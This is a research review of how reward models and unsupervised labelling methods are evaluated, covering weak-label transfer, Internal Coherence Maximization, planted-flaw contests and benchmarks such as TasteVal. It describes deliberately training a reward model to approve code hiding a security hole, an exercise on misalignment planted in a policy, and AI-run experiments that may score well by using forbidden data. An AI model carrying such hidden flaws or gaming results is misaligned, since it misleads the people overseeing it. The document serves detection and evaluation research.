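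Success on one dataset may not carry over to another, even when both have the same goal. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on weak labels from one preference dataset and tested them on others. On its own harmlessness dataset, one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered 1,538% of the accuracy gap between the teacher that supplied its labels and a model trained on correct labels, but its transfer score on another dataset was negative. A tiny gap can produce such a large percentage; if correct labels would improve on the teacher by only 0.1 points, a student that gains 1.5 points recovers 1,500%. Developers should therefore report the accuracies themselves, including on unfamiliar data.

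Le and colleagues also tried penalizing the student when its internal representations moved too far from those of the original pretrained model. The penalty gave the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one student trained with it on helpfulness data scored 2.6 points lower than its weak teacher on a different helpfulness dataset.

### Labels chosen for consistency

Wen, Ankner and colleagues do without a teacher. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts from a pretrained language model and searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. It gives each possible set of labels a score:

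score = α × (sum of ln P(label given all the other labels)) − contradictions

For example, a model might label four claims as true or false: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. Labelling them false, true, false, true fits an ordinary idea of harmlessness. If the model gives each label a 90% probability based on the other three, the logarithms of those probabilities add up to −0.42. With α at 50, a value the researchers used, the score is −21. Reversing all four labels is just as free of contradictions, but if the model gives each reversed label a probability of only 60%, the score is −102.

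Labelling all four claims true creates two contradictions. The formula counts each one twice, once from each side, so the penalty is 4. But identical labels are easy to predict. If each has a probability of 95%, the score is −14, which is better than the score for the sensible labels. The algorithm therefore repairs contradictions before it scores a set of labels.

The search begins with about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and keeps any change that improves the score. To avoid getting stuck early, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as it continues.

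The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models trained on each kind of label.

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | Consistency labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

The consistency labels did almost as well as correct labels, and on the preference task they did better than individual people's labels. They also did better than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors.

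The researchers then used a version of the method to label 5,000 preference pairs and trained a reward model on them. An assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 and trained against this reward model did about as well on average as one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It was better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. A reward model based on Claude Opus 4 scored both assistants, so the comparison would miss any errors that the scoring model shared with them.

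### When consistent labels are wrong

Labels can be perfectly consistent with one another and still follow the wrong criterion. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their algorithm did no better than guessing, because nothing the pretrained model had learned about good poems favored those that mention the sun.

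*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) attributes the method's successes to keeping a model's answers close to what it learned in pretraining. This helps when the model learned the right concept. If a false idea is easier to apply consistently than the true one, the search can settle on the false idea.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this risk with related methods. In one dataset, political statements were labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the researchers asked about accuracy, most methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual accuracy. In another test, they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. The character was right no more often than chance, but the accuracy of most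 methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.

The methods were also too confident about questions with no correct answer. They gave political opinions scores about as extreme as those they gave right and wrong mathematical solutions. Canavan and colleagues did not test Internal Coherence Maximization, but one method they did test, which repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels, had produced similarly accurate labels much more efficiently in earlier work. They warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because developers use these methods when they have no correct labels to check against.

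Consistency is more difficult to check on harder tasks. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem obviously conflict, but a recommendation to run a certain experiment may conflict with thousands of claims about data, hardware and earlier results, and the model has to find those claims itself. AISI notes that nobody knows whether checking a fixed number of related questions is enough to ensure that all the answers are consistent.

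### Contests with planted flaws

Even if a developer cannot label the work, it may be possible to test whether people can find faults in a reward model. UK AISI proposes contests modelled on a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which teams looked for misalignment that had been built into a policy. In the proposed contests, one team would deliberately build a flawed reward model and others would try to find the flaw.

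The organisers would know the correct answer because they planted the flaw, for instance by training a reward model to approve code that hides a particular security hole. They would also need to include sound reward models, or a team could succeed by calling every model flawed. Ordinary benchmark accuracy would be little help to the teams, since a rare flaw barely changes it. Teams could instead search for bad answers that score highly or examine the reward model's internal representations, which AISI also suggests as a way to detect exploitable errors.

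Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, as was the case with factual errors in the tests for RewardBench 2. AISI raises a related concern that if developers fix each exploit they notice during ordinary development, the ones that remain will be the hardest to notice. A contest could measure this effect by having the builders repair every flaw the other teams find and then holding another round.

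### Scoring research advice by its results

Advice about which experiment to run is hard to judge beforehand, though the results sometimes make it easy. Most tests of such advice still use people's opinions instead of results. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared AI safety research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals and an estimated human agreement of 77%. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points because there are so few pairs. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Even with more time, they might agree on an experiment that would fail.

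A benchmark could label its answers by experimental results instead of human judgments. Its developers would take research problems with measurable goals and collect two proposals for the next experiment on each. The same coding agent would carry out both proposals with equal computing power, and the one with the better result on hidden test data would be the correct choice. A reward model would see only the problem, the earlier results and the two proposals. Its score would be the share of pairs in which it chose correctly.

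*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows that much of this is practical. It tests how well 20 language models choose experiments on eight original AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and its final score comes from test data the model never sees.

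The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They measured how much computing time a model needed to match a result. A model that took 20 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 40 was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts on average (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

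Separating the choice of experiment from the coding did not seem to distort the results. Opus 4.8 was about as efficient when it did both jobs (0.80 times the experts' efficiency) as when it only chose the experiments (0.84 times).

TasteVal rates models that choose experiments rather than reward models that rank proposals, but one part of it is close to the proposed benchmark. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict each experiment's score. They divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores, so a prediction that was off by 1 point had an error of 0.5 if scores had been changing by 2 points at a time. Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation accounted for at least 0.21. By 2026, language models had closed about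 half the gap between those two figures. Jaffe and Sherburn could also pair experiments from the same attempt and test reward models on the pairs, since they have both the descriptions and the results.

### Separating research judgement from general ability

AISI wants scores on a research-advice benchmark to be uncorrelated with broader progress from more computing power and from training on tasks with checkable answers. Otherwise, scores might rise just because language models had improved in general, even if no method of training reward models had worked.

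TasteVal does not meet this condition. Among leading models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, explained 95% of the variation in research efficiency on a logarithmic scale, with separate trend lines for models before December 2025 and later ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since any two abilities that improved between 2023 and 2026 will look related. A fairer check would compare reward models built from the same base model with different training methods, so that general ability varied much less.

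A low correlation with general ability is not enough, because a benchmark with random labels would have one too. The developers would also need to show that reward models got similar scores on a second set of questions and that following the reward models' advice led to better research. Benchmark scores may never be completely independent of general ability, since judging an experiment well takes general knowledge. A more realistic aim is for the benchmark to predict research results better than general ability alone does.

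AISI also asks for datasets on which stronger models do no better than weaker ones, or do worse. A developer could look for pairs in which the more impressive proposal failed. But selecting pairs that strong models get wrong would also select pairs with incorrect labels, so the developer would have to rerun the experiments behind the selected pairs first.

### Problems with using results as labels

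Luck can decide which experiment does better. Suppose one proposal is truly better by 1 point, but repeated runs of either have a standard deviation of 1 point. If each runs once, the better proposal wins only 76% of the time. Averaging four runs of each raises this to 92%. If each run took 40 hours at $2.50 an hour, the price Jaffe and Sherburn use, running every proposal four times for a benchmark of 500 pairs would cost $400,000 in computing time alone. Experiments that need thousands of chips would cost far more.

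The results might also reward the wrong kind of advice. Trivial tuning can raise a score, while researchers can learn why an approach does not work from an experiment that fails to raise it. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a wholly new component, so TasteVal provides little evidence of how well models recognise original ideas.

Real research also often lacks a clear measure of success. When the researchers hid the scoring method and validation data on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. A reward model that ranks proposals well when the goal is explicit may do worse when the goal is unclear, which is when people most need its advice.

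Contamination and clues to authorship are risks here, as in other benchmarks. To avoid contamination, developers would need to keep the experiments private, as Jaffe and Sherburn do, or keep replacing them. They would also need to pair proposals by the same author so that models can't use clues to authorship to choose between them.

Results can also hide errors. An experiment may score well because its code used forbidden data, and a person who cannot judge the proposal may not notice the cheating either. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor inspect every attempt and checked the flagged submissions by hand, but they could have missed violations that the auditor did not flag. For some work, such as checking that a large program contains no hidden security holes, there may never be a clear result.
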